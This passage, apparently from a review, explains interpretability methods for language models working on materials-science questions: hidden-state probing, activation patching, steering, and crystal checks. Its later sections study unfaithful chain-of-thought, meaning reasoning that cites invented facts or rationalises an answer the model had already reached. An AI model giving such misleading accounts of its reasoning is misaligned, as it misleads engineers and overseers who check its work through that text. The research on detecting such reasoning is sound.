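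The test needs prompts that vary the mechanism and the direction of change separately, such as one where the grain size rises and one where the temperature falls. Three prompts for each of the four combinations of mechanism and direction make 12. If the hidden states group by mechanism, nearly all 12 should have a nearest neighbour with the same mechanism. If they group only by whether the quantity rises or falls, all 12 should have a nearest neighbour with the same direction, but only about five should match on mechanism, roughly the number expected by chance.

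The neighbourhoods in Buehler's audit fit both explanations, so they aren't evidence for either one, and the audit doesn't show that Gemma ignores physics. The result is still important because interpretability papers often plot neatly grouped hidden states, and these plots are easy to overinterpret. Lei and Cooper, for example, needed the patching experiment to show that the arrangement in their periodic-table maps had any effect on the model's output.

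*MultiEcho* (2026) reports a related failure in models that learn to predict how a physical scene will develop. In one experiment, objects had different internal damping but matching positions and velocities when the prediction began, so a model needed information about the material to predict what would happen next. Two systems, C-JEPA and AC, met the study's criteria for representing visible compression. But predictions of the material-dependent future from their internal states scored −0.066 and 0.339, compared with 0.817 for a benchmark based on the visual history. *MultiEcho* concludes that geometric regularities alone do not show that a model has learned a physical law.

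### Reversing the physical input

Buehler's third test used the counterfactual prompt pairs and measured how the hidden state moved when only the direction of the physical input changed. If h_up is the state when the input rises and h_down is the state when it falls, the movement is

Δ = h_up − h_down

Calculating this movement requires no further training. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning a model or using a high-capacity probe can change the representations researchers want to measure. They recommend testing frozen representations instead.

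The movement then needs something to compare it with. One option is a reference direction u that stands for "the output rises", with the cosine as the score:

cosine = (Δ · u) / (‖Δ‖ ‖u‖)

A cosine of 1 means the state moves exactly along the reference direction, 0 means it moves at a right angle to that direction, and −1 means it moves the opposite way. The example below uses made-up two-dimensional states and the reference direction (1, 0).

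| Input that rises | Effect on yield strength | Movement | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislocation density | Rises (direct law) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| Thickness of the paper label | None (neutral) | (0.02, 0.1) | 0.20 |
| Grain size | Falls (inverse law) | (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.98 |

The second number in each movement is 0.1, even for the label, because the words and numbers in the prompt changed in the same way each time. Only the first number reflects the physics. Subtracting the neutral movement from the other two gives (0.58, 0) and (−0.52, 0), and the cosines become exactly 1 and −1.

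The cosine for the neutral case is a little misleading. It is 0.20 even though the state hardly moved in the reference direction, because the cosine ignores length and the whole movement is small. A movement of (0.02, 0.001) would have a cosine of 0.999 and be just as unimportant. The distance moved along the reference direction is therefore worth reporting too, and is 0.6, 0.02 and −0.5 in the table.

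Number comparison can't produce this pattern by itself, because it would move the state the same way for dislocation density and grain size.

Buehler tested 60 "frozen" relations, presumably fixed before the analysis. The movements of the hidden states ordered direct, neutral and inverse laws correctly. Forty of the relations had a direction, and the movement was correct for 39 of them. Lexical controls, which check whether the wording alone could explain the result, were near chance. The same model's neighbourhoods were ambiguous, but the result was much clearer when only the physical input changed.

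### How strong the result is

If the direction were a coin toss for each law, the probability of getting at least 39 of 40 right would be about 1 in 27 billion. The 95 percent interval for the success rate is roughly 87 to 99.6 percent. Both figures assume the laws are independent, and some may not be. For example, diffusion and creep rates both rise with temperature for closely related reasons, and texts describe them in similar words, so a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the other correctly too.

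In the extreme case, the 40 laws could form 10 groups of four, with results that always agree within each group. The test would then contain only 10 independent observations, and even a perfect score would give an interval of about 72 to 100 percent. Buehler's one error rules out perfect agreement within groups of four, but the effective number of independent observations could still be well below 40. To check this, a researcher could leave out one family of laws at a time when choosing the layer and the reference direction, then test those choices on the omitted family.

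How the reference direction is obtained also matters. If a researcher averages the movement across the direct laws and then includes those same laws in the test, some of the agreement is built in. A researcher could instead subtract the Jacobian lens vector for "falls" from the one for "rises". This avoids fitting the direction to the test, but it creates another problem, because these vectors describe what the model is likely to say.

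In the model's last layers, the hidden state at the last token is used to predict the next word. If the model is about to answer "rises", this state will move towards "rises" however the model reached that answer. A correct movement in a late layer may therefore add little evidence beyond the correct answer itself. Finding the movement in an earlier layer, or with prompts that don't ask for a direction, would be more informative. For example, the prompt could give the change in grain size and then ask which of two steel bars to use for a heavily loaded bracket.

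The result also concerns one small model. Success on several unrelated models would be much stronger evidence that the method detects something general.

### A stated rule or stored physics

Buehler asked whether the movement followed the constitutive law supplied to the model, which therefore didn't have to recall it. The model had to combine the law with the direction of the input. For example, if strength falls as grain size rises, and grain size falls, then strength rises. This calculation is simple, but it requires both parts, which is consistent with the lexical controls being near chance.

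A model could do the same calculation without knowing anything about metals. If told that "the zeff of a plate falls as its morn rises", it could correctly infer that the zeff rises when the morn falls. Buehler's result is therefore as consistent with the model following a rule as with it using stored knowledge of physics.

Changing the supplied rule would help to separate the two. In each of the following prompts, the input rises.

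| Prompt | If the state follows the stated rule | If the state follows stored physics |
|---|---|---|
| Grain size and strength, with the correct law | Moves towards "falls" | Moves towards "falls" |
| Grain size and strength, with no law | No prediction | Moves towards "falls" |
| Grain size and strength, with the law reversed | Moves towards "rises" | Moves towards "falls" |
| Invented quantities, with an inverse law | Moves towards "falls" | No prediction |

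The first row can't distinguish the explanations. The reversed law is the most useful test, but it needs careful wording. If the prompt says "assume that strength rises with grain size", a model should follow the assumption even if it has learned that the assumption is false. If the prompt presents the false law as a fact, the model may follow it, reject it or represent both answers at different layers. The prompt without a law is easier to interpret and closer to how engineers often ask questions.

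Following a supplied rule is still valuable. An engineer may want the model to use a relation measured on the company's own alloy instead of the textbook one. For grains smaller than about 10 nanometres, the engineer might supply data showing that further refinement makes the metal softer. A model that reverted to its stored knowledge of the Hall-Petch relation would wrongly predict that the metal gets harder. Following supplied rules and applying stored physics are useful for different tasks, so a study should state which ability it tests.

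### From direction to size

How far the hidden state moves can help show whether it also tracks the size of the effect. With the mild-steel constants from earlier, refining the grains from 100 to 25 micrometres adds 74 MPa to the yield strength, while refining from 100 to 4 micrometres adds 296 MPa, four times as much. If the hidden state moves in proportion to the change in strength, it should move four times as far for the second refinement as for the first.

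Other explanations predict different ratios. If the movement is proportional to the difference between the two printed numbers, which is 75 in one case and 96 in the other, the longer movement should be about 1.3 times the shorter one. If it is proportional to the difference in the logarithm of grain size, the ratio should be about 2.3. A researcher could compare these predictions over many grain sizes. The model might also encode strength on a nonlinear scale, which a researcher could check by fitting the scale on one set of grain sizes and testing it on another.

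Getting the direction right is enough for some engineering questions, such as whether to look for a steel with finer or coarser grains, but often not when two processes compete. Dong and colleagues point out that several mechanisms act at once in real materials and that their relative contributions change with processing. In the earlier example of a heat treatment, the loss of dislocations outweighs the benefit of finer grains and leaves the steel 26 MPa weaker. If the hidden state moved one unit towards "rises" for the grains and one unit towards "falls" for the dislocations, the movements would cancel and give no basis for predicting a change.

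## Changing hidden states to test what drives an answer

In Buehler's input-reversal test, Gemma's hidden states moved the way the physical laws required, but the model could still have based its answers on something else. To test this, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and see whether the answer changes.

### Patching a state from another run

The Hall-Petch pair from earlier illustrates activation patching. In the source prompt, the grain size changes from 100 to 25 micrometres, and the model answers "rises". In the target prompt, it changes from 25 to 100, and the model answers "falls".

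1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state of one token at one layer.
2. Run the target prompt normally and record the probabilities of "rises" and "falls".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the state of the same token at the same layer with the saved one. The later layers then compute from the replacement.
4. Compare the probabilities with and without the patch.

The tokens in the source and target prompts have to line up. Suppose the source prompt has "100" before "25" and the target has them in the opposite order. If the model splits numbers into digits, "100" takes three tokens and "25" takes two, so the word between them is one position later in the source than in the target. The positions match again after the second number, and a researcher can safely patch there.

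The usual measure of the effect is the change in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of "rises" / probability of "falls")

Suppose "rises" and "falls" are the only two answers, and "rises" has a probability of 60 percent. Its log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If a patch adds 1.0, the log-odds become 1.41, so "rises" is about 4.1 times as likely as "falls" and its probability is about 80 percent. If a second patch adds 1.0 to the log-odds of an answer at 95 percent, the probability rises only to 98 percent. The second patch would look much weaker if measured by probability, although both patches changed the difference between the model's scores for the two words by the same amount.

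Log-odds can also look normal when a patch has damaged the model's output. If a patch leaves "rises" at 0.8 percent and "falls" at 0.2 percent, the log-odds are 1.39, almost the same as in the successful example. But the model now assigns 99 percent of its probability to other words and may be producing nonsense. The combined probability of the two answers should therefore appear next to the log-odds.

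The effect also depends on where the patch goes. Replacing the last token's state after the final layer always transfers the source answer, because the model computes its next word from that state alone. A patch that works at a middle layer is more informative, particularly if patches at the same token fail in earlier layers. That would suggest the information reaches the token between those layers.

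### Steering along one direction

A patch replaces everything in a hidden state, including information that has nothing to do with strength. Steering changes only one direction. A common way to find the direction is to average the states from prompts where the answer is "rises" and subtract the average from prompts where it is "falls". If v is the result, the researcher changes the state h to

h + αv

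where α sets the size and sign of the push.

Choosing α is awkward, because a researcher who tries enough values may find one that gives the desired answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing claims about how models explain themselves, uses two interventions that need no such setting. If v has length 1, they are

erase: h − (h · v)v

replace: h + (h′ · v − h · v)v

where h′ is the state from the counterfactual run. For example, let h = (3, 4), h′ = (−2, 5) and v = (1, 0). Erasing gives (0, 4), and replacing gives (−2, 4). A full patch would give (−2, 5), which also changes the second number. Erasing tests whether the model needs the information along v, and replacing tests whether the other value changes the answer as predicted.

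Papers also differ in how many tokens they steer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) follows Gurnee and colleagues in applying a direction at every token in a chosen set of layers. This is a much larger intervention than steering one token, so the same α can produce very different amounts of steering in two studies.

### Controls for an intervention

Any large disturbance might change an answer, so researchers repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same size. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this gradually. Starting from a source state h, it constructs

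‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

where ĥ is the direction of h, û is a random direction at right angles to it, and α is now the share of the original direction that remains. At α = 1 the patch is the original one, and at α = 0 only its size is left. The study applied this control to about 65,000 patches that had led Llama 3.1 8B to the correct answer on 100 school-level maths problems. It concluded that the recovery depended on the content of the state and not just on disturbing the model at that point.

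A random vector is a fairly weak control, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little effect on any particular answer. A vector from an unrelated mechanism is a stronger control. If a vector made from prompts about grain refinement shifts answers about magnetism as much as answers about grain refinement, it probably doesn't carry anything specific to grains.

A negative result also needs a control. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers steered layer-20 states along a direction taken from a probe, with a change 0.4 times the size of the state. They first steered at the point where the model gives its answer, where a working method should have had an effect. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so they treated the steering results as uninterpretable. Without this check, they could easily have concluded that the model didn't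 use the information the probe found.

They then swapped whole hidden states just before the model mentioned one of the candidate answers in its reasoning. The swap often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, while noise of the same size did so in only 0.3 percent of cases. But the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of the swapped runs, compared with 0.3 percent of runs without any intervention. A materials study that measured only the next word could therefore overstate a swap's effect on the final answer. For example, a swap might make the model write "diffusion" instead of "creep" without changing the heat treatment it recommends.

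### Buehler's interventions

In each of 12 matched cases, Buehler could shift Gemma 4 E4B's answer probabilities both towards and away from the physically appropriate outcome by intervening on selected internal states. He also patched in states from counterfactual prompts, which transferred opposing decisions to questions about other mechanisms and to other answer formats. This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model's answers to materials questions depend on internal states that researchers can find and change.

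With only twelve cases, a result of 12 out of 12 is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, the lower end of the 95 percent interval. The result also reflects only the direction of each shift, so a shift from 60 to 61 percent counts as much as one from 60 to 95 percent.

Moving the answer both ways adds less evidence than it seems to. A model responds roughly linearly to small changes in its hidden states, so if adding a vector, even a random one, raises the log-odds by 0.3, subtracting it will lower them by about 0.3. The two-way result does rule out the possibility that any disturbance makes the model less confident. The stronger evidence is that the answer shifted in the direction the physics predicts in every case, which would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if each case were a coin toss.

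That figure assumes the researcher chose the layer, token and vector before looking at these cases. If a researcher instead tried 1,200 places unrelated to the physics, with independent results, the chance that at least one would score 12 out of 12 would be about 25 percent. The paper's Hugging Face page links to datasets of its prompts and latent vectors, so other researchers can repeat the work on new cases.

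### Shared physics or a general signal

The transfer across mechanisms is harder to interpret. A state from a question about grain size might affect the answer to a question about diffusion because the model represents both laws in a similar way. But the state might instead carry only the word "falls" or a preference for the second option in a list. A preference for the second option is less likely to be the explanation if the effect also transfers to an answer format that has no options or lists them in a different order.

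*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the directions researchers find by probing and steering follow how a model distributes probability over possible answers, rather than concepts such as truthfulness. If so, a direction that changes answers about ten different mechanisms may reflect this general signal and have little to do with any of the mechanisms.

A suitable set of target prompts can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the source prompt says that grain size rises and asks what happens to yield strength, with the options "A. rises" and "B. falls". The correct answer is B. The researcher patches the hidden state from this prompt into four prompts about how temperature affects the diffusion rate, which rises with temperature.

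| Target prompt | Answer without patch | If the patch carries "falls" | If it carries "option B" | If it carries "output moves against input" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature falls; A. rises, B. falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Temperature falls; A. falls, B. rises | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Temperature rises; A. rises, B. falls | Rises | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Temperature rises; A. falls, B. rises | Rises | Falls | Rises | Falls |

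Each of the three explanations predicts a different pattern of answers across the four prompts. If a study only raised the temperature and always listed "rises" first, all three would predict the same flip to "falls".

The patch may carry a mixture of effects, and we can use the log-odds to separate them. Suppose the shifts towards "rises" in the four rows are −0.6, 0.2, −1.0 and −0.2. Their average, −0.4, is the general pull towards "falls". The shift averages 0 when "rises" is option B and −0.8 when it is option A, and half of this difference, 0.4, is the effect of position. The shift averages −0.2 when the temperature falls and −0.6 when the temperature rises, and half of this difference, only 0.2, is the part that carries the form of the law.

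Even that part might not be physics, because umbrella sales also tend to fall when the price rises. If a state from a question about umbrellas has the same effect on the diffusion prompts, the model is using a general representation of inverse relations. Stronger transfer between mechanisms with a common cause would be evidence for shared physics. For example, creep at high temperature often depends on diffusion. If the model represents this connection, a state from a creep question should affect a diffusion question more than a state from a magnetism question does, with the wording and the form of the law matched as closely as possible.

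### Patching and steering on crystal structures

Gan, Zhu and Wang (2025), in the NeurIPS workshop paper *Latent Crystallographic Microscope*, applied these methods to crystals written as text. They first tested whether a model can recognise two common file formats, CIF and POSCAR, and extract properties from them. They then used activation patching to locate the layers where three abilities arise: correcting an atom's coordinates, judging whether a crystal is thermodynamically stable, and checking that its charges add up to zero. Finally, they injected "stability vectors" at the layer they had identified to try to make the model generate more stable crystals. The public description of their code doesn't include the models, layers or effect sizes, so readers can't judge from it how well the methods worked.

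The charge check shows why the location of a patch matters. In aluminium oxide, Al₂O₃, aluminium usually has a charge of +3 and oxygen −2, so the total is 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0. For the made-up formula Al₂O₄, the total is −2. If a researcher patches the early state of the "3" into the place of the "4", the model may answer that the second formula is neutral only because the patch has in effect changed it to Al₂O₃. Patching the last token one layer at a time is a better way to find where the answer appears.

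The charge-neutrality rule has exceptions. In magnesium peroxide, MgO₂, each oxygen has a charge of −1, so assuming the usual charges would wrongly mark the compound as unbalanced. The rule is also little use for alloys such as Ni₃Al, whose atoms share electrons. A layer that appears to check charge neutrality could therefore be applying a textbook rule where it doesn't hold.

### How steering goes wrong in engineering

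A steered answer can satisfy one requirement and break another, so a study that scores only strength can miss a failure in creep. The part described earlier had limits on both, and its creep rate could be at most 40 times that of the steel with 100-micrometre grains. Grains of 30 micrometres met both limits, with a strength of about 205 MPa and a creep rate 37 times that of the 100-micrometre steel. If a push towards "stronger" changes the answer to 25 micrometres, the strength rises to about 218 MPa, but the creep rate rises to 64 times, which is over the limit.

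This can happen even if the model represents the two properties separately, because their directions may overlap. If the cosine between the directions for strength and creep life is −0.5, a push of 2 units towards strength is also a push of 1 unit away from creep life. The researcher could remove the overlap from the vector, but in real steel the two properties do conflict when the grains get smaller. If the model predicted both higher strength and longer creep life after steering, it might be failing to account for that trade-off.

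The size of the effect can be wrong as well. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (2026) measures it as

error = |predicted change − reference change| / scale

where the researcher fixes the scale in advance. Suppose a patch changes the grain size that the model uses from 100 to 25 micrometres, and its answer for the strength goes from 144 to 200 MPa. The change is 56 MPa instead of 74, so with a scale of 74 MPa the error is 0.24. If the strength had dropped by 74 MPa, the error would be 2.

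The paper distinguishes such interventions from changes that should not affect the physical answer, such as switching units or reordering the options. It recommends scoring correctness together with consistency, which makes sense because a model that always answered "144 MPa" would be consistent whether or not that was correct.

A large push can also take the model outside its normal states. Most models rescale each hidden state before using it, so a large push shrinks the original content. If the push is at right angles to the state and twice as large, the original content shrinks to about 45 percent of its former size. If the push is ten times as large, the content shrinks to about 10 percent, and the information about which alloy the question concerns may become too faint for the model to use. The resulting answer is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

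Researchers can check a steering result by measuring how far ordinary hidden states extend along the steering direction. If ordinary states lie between −3 and 3 and the push moves them to 12, the result is suspect. Researchers can also test pushes of several sizes. An effect that appears with small pushes and grows steadily is much more convincing than one that appears only with the largest push, when the text is also becoming incoherent.

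Correcting steered states may not be enough to keep the output plausible. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, steered three biochemical properties in ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They used a second model, trained on ESM-2's normal internal states, to bring the steered states back into the usual range. This made steering effective, and the corrected states looked normal. But after several rounds of generation, when they fed the finished sequences back into ESM-2, the proteins had become less structurally plausible. They attribute this to how much of each sequence the procedure rewrote and to the decoder that turned states into sequences, not to the correction. Generated crystals need the same check for structural plausibility, since a normal-looking hidden state does not guarantee it.

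### Checking the crystals with independent calculations

A model steered towards stability shouldn't be used to assess whether its crystals are stable, because the steering may also affect its assessments. Other software needs to run the checks, starting with those that take the least compute.

The first check is whether the file describes a possible crystal with the requested composition and no overlapping atoms, and the next is whether the crystal has the right symmetry. *CrystalReasoner* (2026), a study of crystal generation from written instructions, accepts a structure if it has at least the requested symmetry. This rule is reasonable for many purposes but too lenient for some. For example, barium titanate is piezoelectric in its tetragonal form but not in its more symmetric cubic form, and the rule would accept the cubic crystal even if an engineer had asked for the tetragonal one.

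Checking stability takes more computing. *CrystalFormer-CSP* (2025) relaxes each generated structure into a lower-energy arrangement using a machine-learned force field, a fast model of the forces between atoms. It then ranks the results by their energy above the hull, the energy per atom a crystal could release by separating into more stable compounds.

Suppose a model generates a compound AB with a formation energy of −0.45 electronvolts (eV) per atom, which makes it more stable than pure A and pure B. But if A₃B is already known at −0.40 eV per atom and AB₃ at −0.60, an equal mixture of the two has the same composition as AB and an average energy of −0.50. AB is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, so it isn't the most stable arrangement, though it might still be possible to make, as diamond is.

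Density functional theory is slower and usually more reliable than a force field, so researchers often keep it for the best candidates. *Large Language Models Are Innate Crystal Structure Generators* (Gan, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78.38 percent of structures were metastable according to machine-learned force fields, while density functional theory confirmed 31.7 percent as stable. Metastability is a weaker requirement than stability, so we can't use the gap to work out how often the force fields were wrong. Any success rate needs its method and threshold next to it, because a claim of "more stable crystals" depends heavily on both.

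The comparison also needs unsteered crystals and crystals made with random vectors of the same size, all from the same prompts. Language models make many mistakes with crystal files even without steering. In *LATHE* (2026), GPT-4o had to write the new file directly and succeeded on 18 of 40 requests to modify a crystal. Claude Code, which could run scientific software, succeeded on 29.

Counting only the stable structures can make steering look better than it is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 unsteered crystals pass the stability test, and 280 of those are distinct. With a stability vector, 450 pass, but only 50 are distinct. The vector has probably pushed the model towards a few familiar structures, such as that of table salt, which doesn't help someone looking for new materials.

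The researcher can catch broken requirements with a list like the one in *LATHE*, which splits each request into items that specify a property, the atoms concerned and a target value. Scoring every crystal on every item would show, for example, whether a vector that improves stability also closes the band gap the engineer asked for. *AtomSteer* (2026) likewise tests stability separately from the property it steers. It steers a crystal generator, which is not a language model, to place magnetic atoms in a chosen pattern, then applies a four-stage stability filter.

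## Comparing written reasoning with what the model computes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked for the strength of the earlier mild steel with 25-micrometre grains, a model might write that the grain boundaries contribute 148 MPa and that adding 70 MPa gives 218 MPa. These steps are correct, but the model could have recalled 218 MPa from a worked example and then written a derivation that ends there. The text would be the same in both cases. However, only a model that uses the derivation is likely to give the right strength for a different steel.

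Written reasoning can have three separate properties. It is correct if its statements are true and its steps follow from one another. It is plausible if experts find it convincing. It is faithful if the answer depends on the steps in the way the text describes. Reasoning that contains the earlier mistake with millimetres, which gives 74.7 MPa instead of 218 MPa, is incorrect, but it would be faithful if the wrong value led to the wrong answer. An engineer could then find the error by reading the text.

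Some papers use "faithful" in a different sense. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) uses a grading prompt to check whether a model's derivation supports its final answer. A response fails if, for example, two errors cancel or the model replaces its own computed value with one from the literature. This catches contradictions in the text, but a model can still write a consistent derivation that it didn't use to reach its answer.

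### What the materials studies measure

None of the three main materials studies of model reasoning tests faithfulness, although two of them use language that suggests it.

*Mechanisms of Matter* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2025) introduced MatterMech, a benchmark of 4,800 questions about making nanomaterials across eight domains, including metals, ceramics, polymers and semiconductors. Half the questions are multiple choice, and half require filling in a missing word or phrase. The best of 14 models scored 62 percent on the multiple-choice questions and 35 percent on the fill-in questions.

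Pu and colleagues also compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with a prompt whose bullet points direct the model to the physical and chemical principles behind the question. The second prompt raised multiple-choice accuracy from 56.3 to 60.5 percent for Marco-o1, from 51.5 to 54.6 percent for QwQ-32B, and from 61.0 to 61.8 percent for Qwen-Max. It also shortened the outputs by 8 to 20 percent. The accuracy gains show only that more final answers were correct. The prompt may have led the models to apply the principles, or it may just have kept them on topic.

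*Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,645 materials problems built from published papers, with a focus on batteries. In one problem, a cathode loses capacity because lithium ions move through it too slowly and it gives off oxygen. The system being tested has to propose a remedy and explain why it should work.

One of the six scores is called Reasoning Chain Fidelity, but it measures the form of the text. It is highest when steps are about 80 words long, repeat little, and end close to the wording of the proposal. Each pair of neighbouring steps also gets a score of

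1 − |J − 0.25| / 0.75

where J is the number of words the two steps share, divided by the number of different words in both. Replacing "suppresses oxygen loss" with "accelerates oxygen loss" in every step and in the proposal would reverse the chemistry and leave the score almost unchanged.

A Gemini model scored 0.746 on this measure but 0.038 on mechanistic specificity, which rises with the use of technical terms, quantities with units and named measurement techniques. ChemDFM-8B, a model trained on chemistry, scored 0.554 and 0.171 on the same two measures. These results are mainly evidence about plausibility, and the evidence is indirect because the scores are based on word patterns, not experts' judgments.

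The third study did ask experts. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciReasoner, a model that reads proteins, molecules and crystals as special structure tokens and cites these tokens in its reasoning. Experts compared its reasoning with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's without knowing which model had written each. In 177 judgments, they preferred SciReasoner's 94 percent of the time and called a tie another 4 percent of the time, which gives the reported 98 percent. For crystals, the figure was 95 percent.

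The experts' scores are good evidence that the reasoning is plausible, and some evidence that it is correct, since the experts also scored how well it used the evidence. Experts can't judge from the text whether the reasoning is faithful, although Tang and colleagues describe the result as reflecting faithful reasoning.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Without structure tokens, SciReasoner's reasoning relied on chemical composition, and it overestimated the pore size of a porous crystal nearly tenfold. With the tokens, its reasoning used the crystal's symmetry and the bonding of its cobalt atoms, and its prediction was close to the true value. The structure therefore affects both the reasoning and the answer, but it could affect the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. To test this, a researcher would have to keep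 the structure tokens and change only the reasoning.

### False claims beside correct answers

Chemists have run this kind of test on molecules, where software can check many of a model's claims. *Chem-R* (2025) introduced a chemistry model of the same name and reported that human experts had found its reasoning chemically sound. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, then tested Chem-R and three other reasoning models on twelve tasks. In one task, the model reads a description of a molecule and writes its structure in SMILES. In 35 percent of 3,300 responses, Chem-R's reasoning mentioned a functional group that was absent from the description, the model's answer and the reference molecule. This happened in about 31 percent of responses with exactly correct answers, and only slightly more often in those with incorrect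 answers.

Li and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing correct functional-group names in the reasoning with wrong ones and letting the model write its answer again. In 669 cases where Chem-R had originally been right, this made 5.1 percent of the answers wrong. The same change in the task description made 41.3 percent wrong. Across models and tasks, changing the reasoning made 1 to 11 percent of answers wrong, while changing the description made 16 to 78 percent wrong.

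Replacing all of Chem-R's reasoning with the reasoning for a different molecule still changed about 30 percent of its correct answers. Chem-R also drafts pieces of SMILES as it reasons, and replacing a draft with a valid but wrong structure made 11.4 percent of answers wrong. In the same responses, changing the names in the functional-group claims, which a chemist would read as the explanation, made half as many answers wrong.

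Li and colleagues then trained Chem-R further, rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning contained no invented functional groups. The share of invented claims fell from 22.6 to 4.3 percent, with no measurable loss of performance. Changing the functional-group names now made only 1.8 percent of answers wrong, so the claims were more often correct but had no more influence on the answer. The retrained model also wrote out its complete answer during the reasoning more often, so it may sometimes choose a structure first and then describe it accurately.

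### Testing a calculation about steel

A similar test for materials could start with a prompt that gives the mild-steel constants and a grain size of 25 micrometres, and asks for the yield strength and whether it meets a minimum of 200 MPa. Once the model has written that the grain boundaries contribute 148 MPa, the researcher changes this to 74 MPa and lets the model continue.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes of such an edit, using school arithmetic as an example. In the steel problem, the model may carry the error forward, answering 144 MPa and rejecting the steel, or bypass the edit and still answer 218 MPa. It may also correct the error, which shows that it compared the written value with something else, such as a fresh calculation.

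Testing the effect of a unit error requires a separate edit to the written reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) includes unit-conversion errors among its five kinds of altered reasoning. In the steel problem, the researcher could introduce the millimetre mistake by changing the square root of the grain size from 0.005 to 0.158. A model that relies on its written steps will then answer 74.7 MPa. That answer would be evidence of faithfulness, but an engineer would probably prefer a model that flagged the result as far too low for steel.

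A change too small to alter the answer may still alter its probability. *LIFT* (2025) measures the faithfulness of a step as

log p(answer | question, original reasoning) − log p(answer | question, edited reasoning)

If the probability of "218" falls from 90 to 30 percent, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researcher should also check that "144" became more likely. Useful controls are a rewording that keeps the value at 148 and a change to the grain size in the prompt itself.

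Testing whether a model uses its written reasoning requires reasoning that the model wrote itself. *World Models in Words* (2026) describes a test that used reference explanations for questions about physical scenes. The test changed one variable in the explanation, such as the direction of a force, and asked models that read both images and text whether their answer changed. The answer changed in 84.1 percent of cases, on average across closed models. The models clearly respond to an explanation they are given, but this doesn't show that they had used their own explanations.

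The next step is to check whether the hidden state just before the final answer encodes 148 or 74. A probe trained only on unedited reasoning can't show which, because the written value and the value implied by the prompt are the same there. The researcher needs to train a separate probe for each value, using examples where the two differ.

| Final answer | Value in the hidden state | Likely explanation |
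|---|---|---|
| 144 MPa | 74 | The model uses the written value |
| 144 MPa | 148 | The model holds the original value but adds up the written one |
| 218 MPa | 148 | The model bypasses the written value |
| 218 MPa | 74 | The model has read the written value but doesn't use it |

The state may also encode both values. To find out which one the model uses, the researcher can leave the text at 148 and patch in the states from a run where the model wrote 74. The researcher can also probe the state at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. If that state already indicates that the steel passes, the model may have reached its answer before writing the derivation.

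A model that ignores its written reasoning could still carry out the same steps internally, so a bypass doesn't prove that the text misdescribes the computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. If the answer stays the same when researchers edit the written Hall-Petch step but changes when the model unlearns the relation, the model probably uses the relation without relying on the sentence.

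### Editing the text or patching the states

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used both text edits and patches on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The problems were chains of two to six lookups among invented names and involved no science. The model wrote down the result of each lookup before answering. For each step, they worked out in advance which final answer a different result would lead to, and counted only changes to that answer.

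Editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of cases. Patching the hidden states of the same words at layer 8 of 36, without changing the text, produced it in 76.9 percent. Patching random positions produced it in 11.3 percent. The paper concludes that text editing overstates faithfulness.

Part of the difference may come from the patching method. The answers to these problems depend on facts in the prompt, but patching the relevant fact produced the predicted answer only 83 percent of the time. The method therefore misses some of this dependence, and the true figure may lie between the two results.

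The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 percentage points for two lookups compared with 6.6 for six. The model may therefore not need its written steps to answer the short questions some materials studies ask, such as whether strength rises as grains shrink.

Neither this study nor the chemistry study covers the whole procedure for a scientific problem. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched hidden states but used invented names. Li and colleagues used real molecules but changed only the text. Neither study included alloys, crystals or batteries.

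### How much to rely on written reasoning

The case for relying on written reasoning is strongest for long calculations. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can do before it produces a token. A question that requires calculating grain size, yield strength and creep rate, then choosing between two heat treatments, may exceed that limit. The written values then serve as the model's working memory. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. In *World Models in Words*, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 73.2 percent of the questions correctly when it wrote out the physical states and 31.4 percent when it gave only an answer.

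Even when a model needs its written reasoning, some of the steps may not affect its answer. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that passed Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching test fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six. For Qwen3-4B, it stayed between 75 and 79 percent. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests that shortened, corrupted or paraphrased the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models. It likewise describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

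Partial reasoning can also be of little use. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports an experiment in which scientific agents received the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps helped them build workflows, but they improved at identifying inorganic substances and planning chemical syntheses only when they received almost the entire run.

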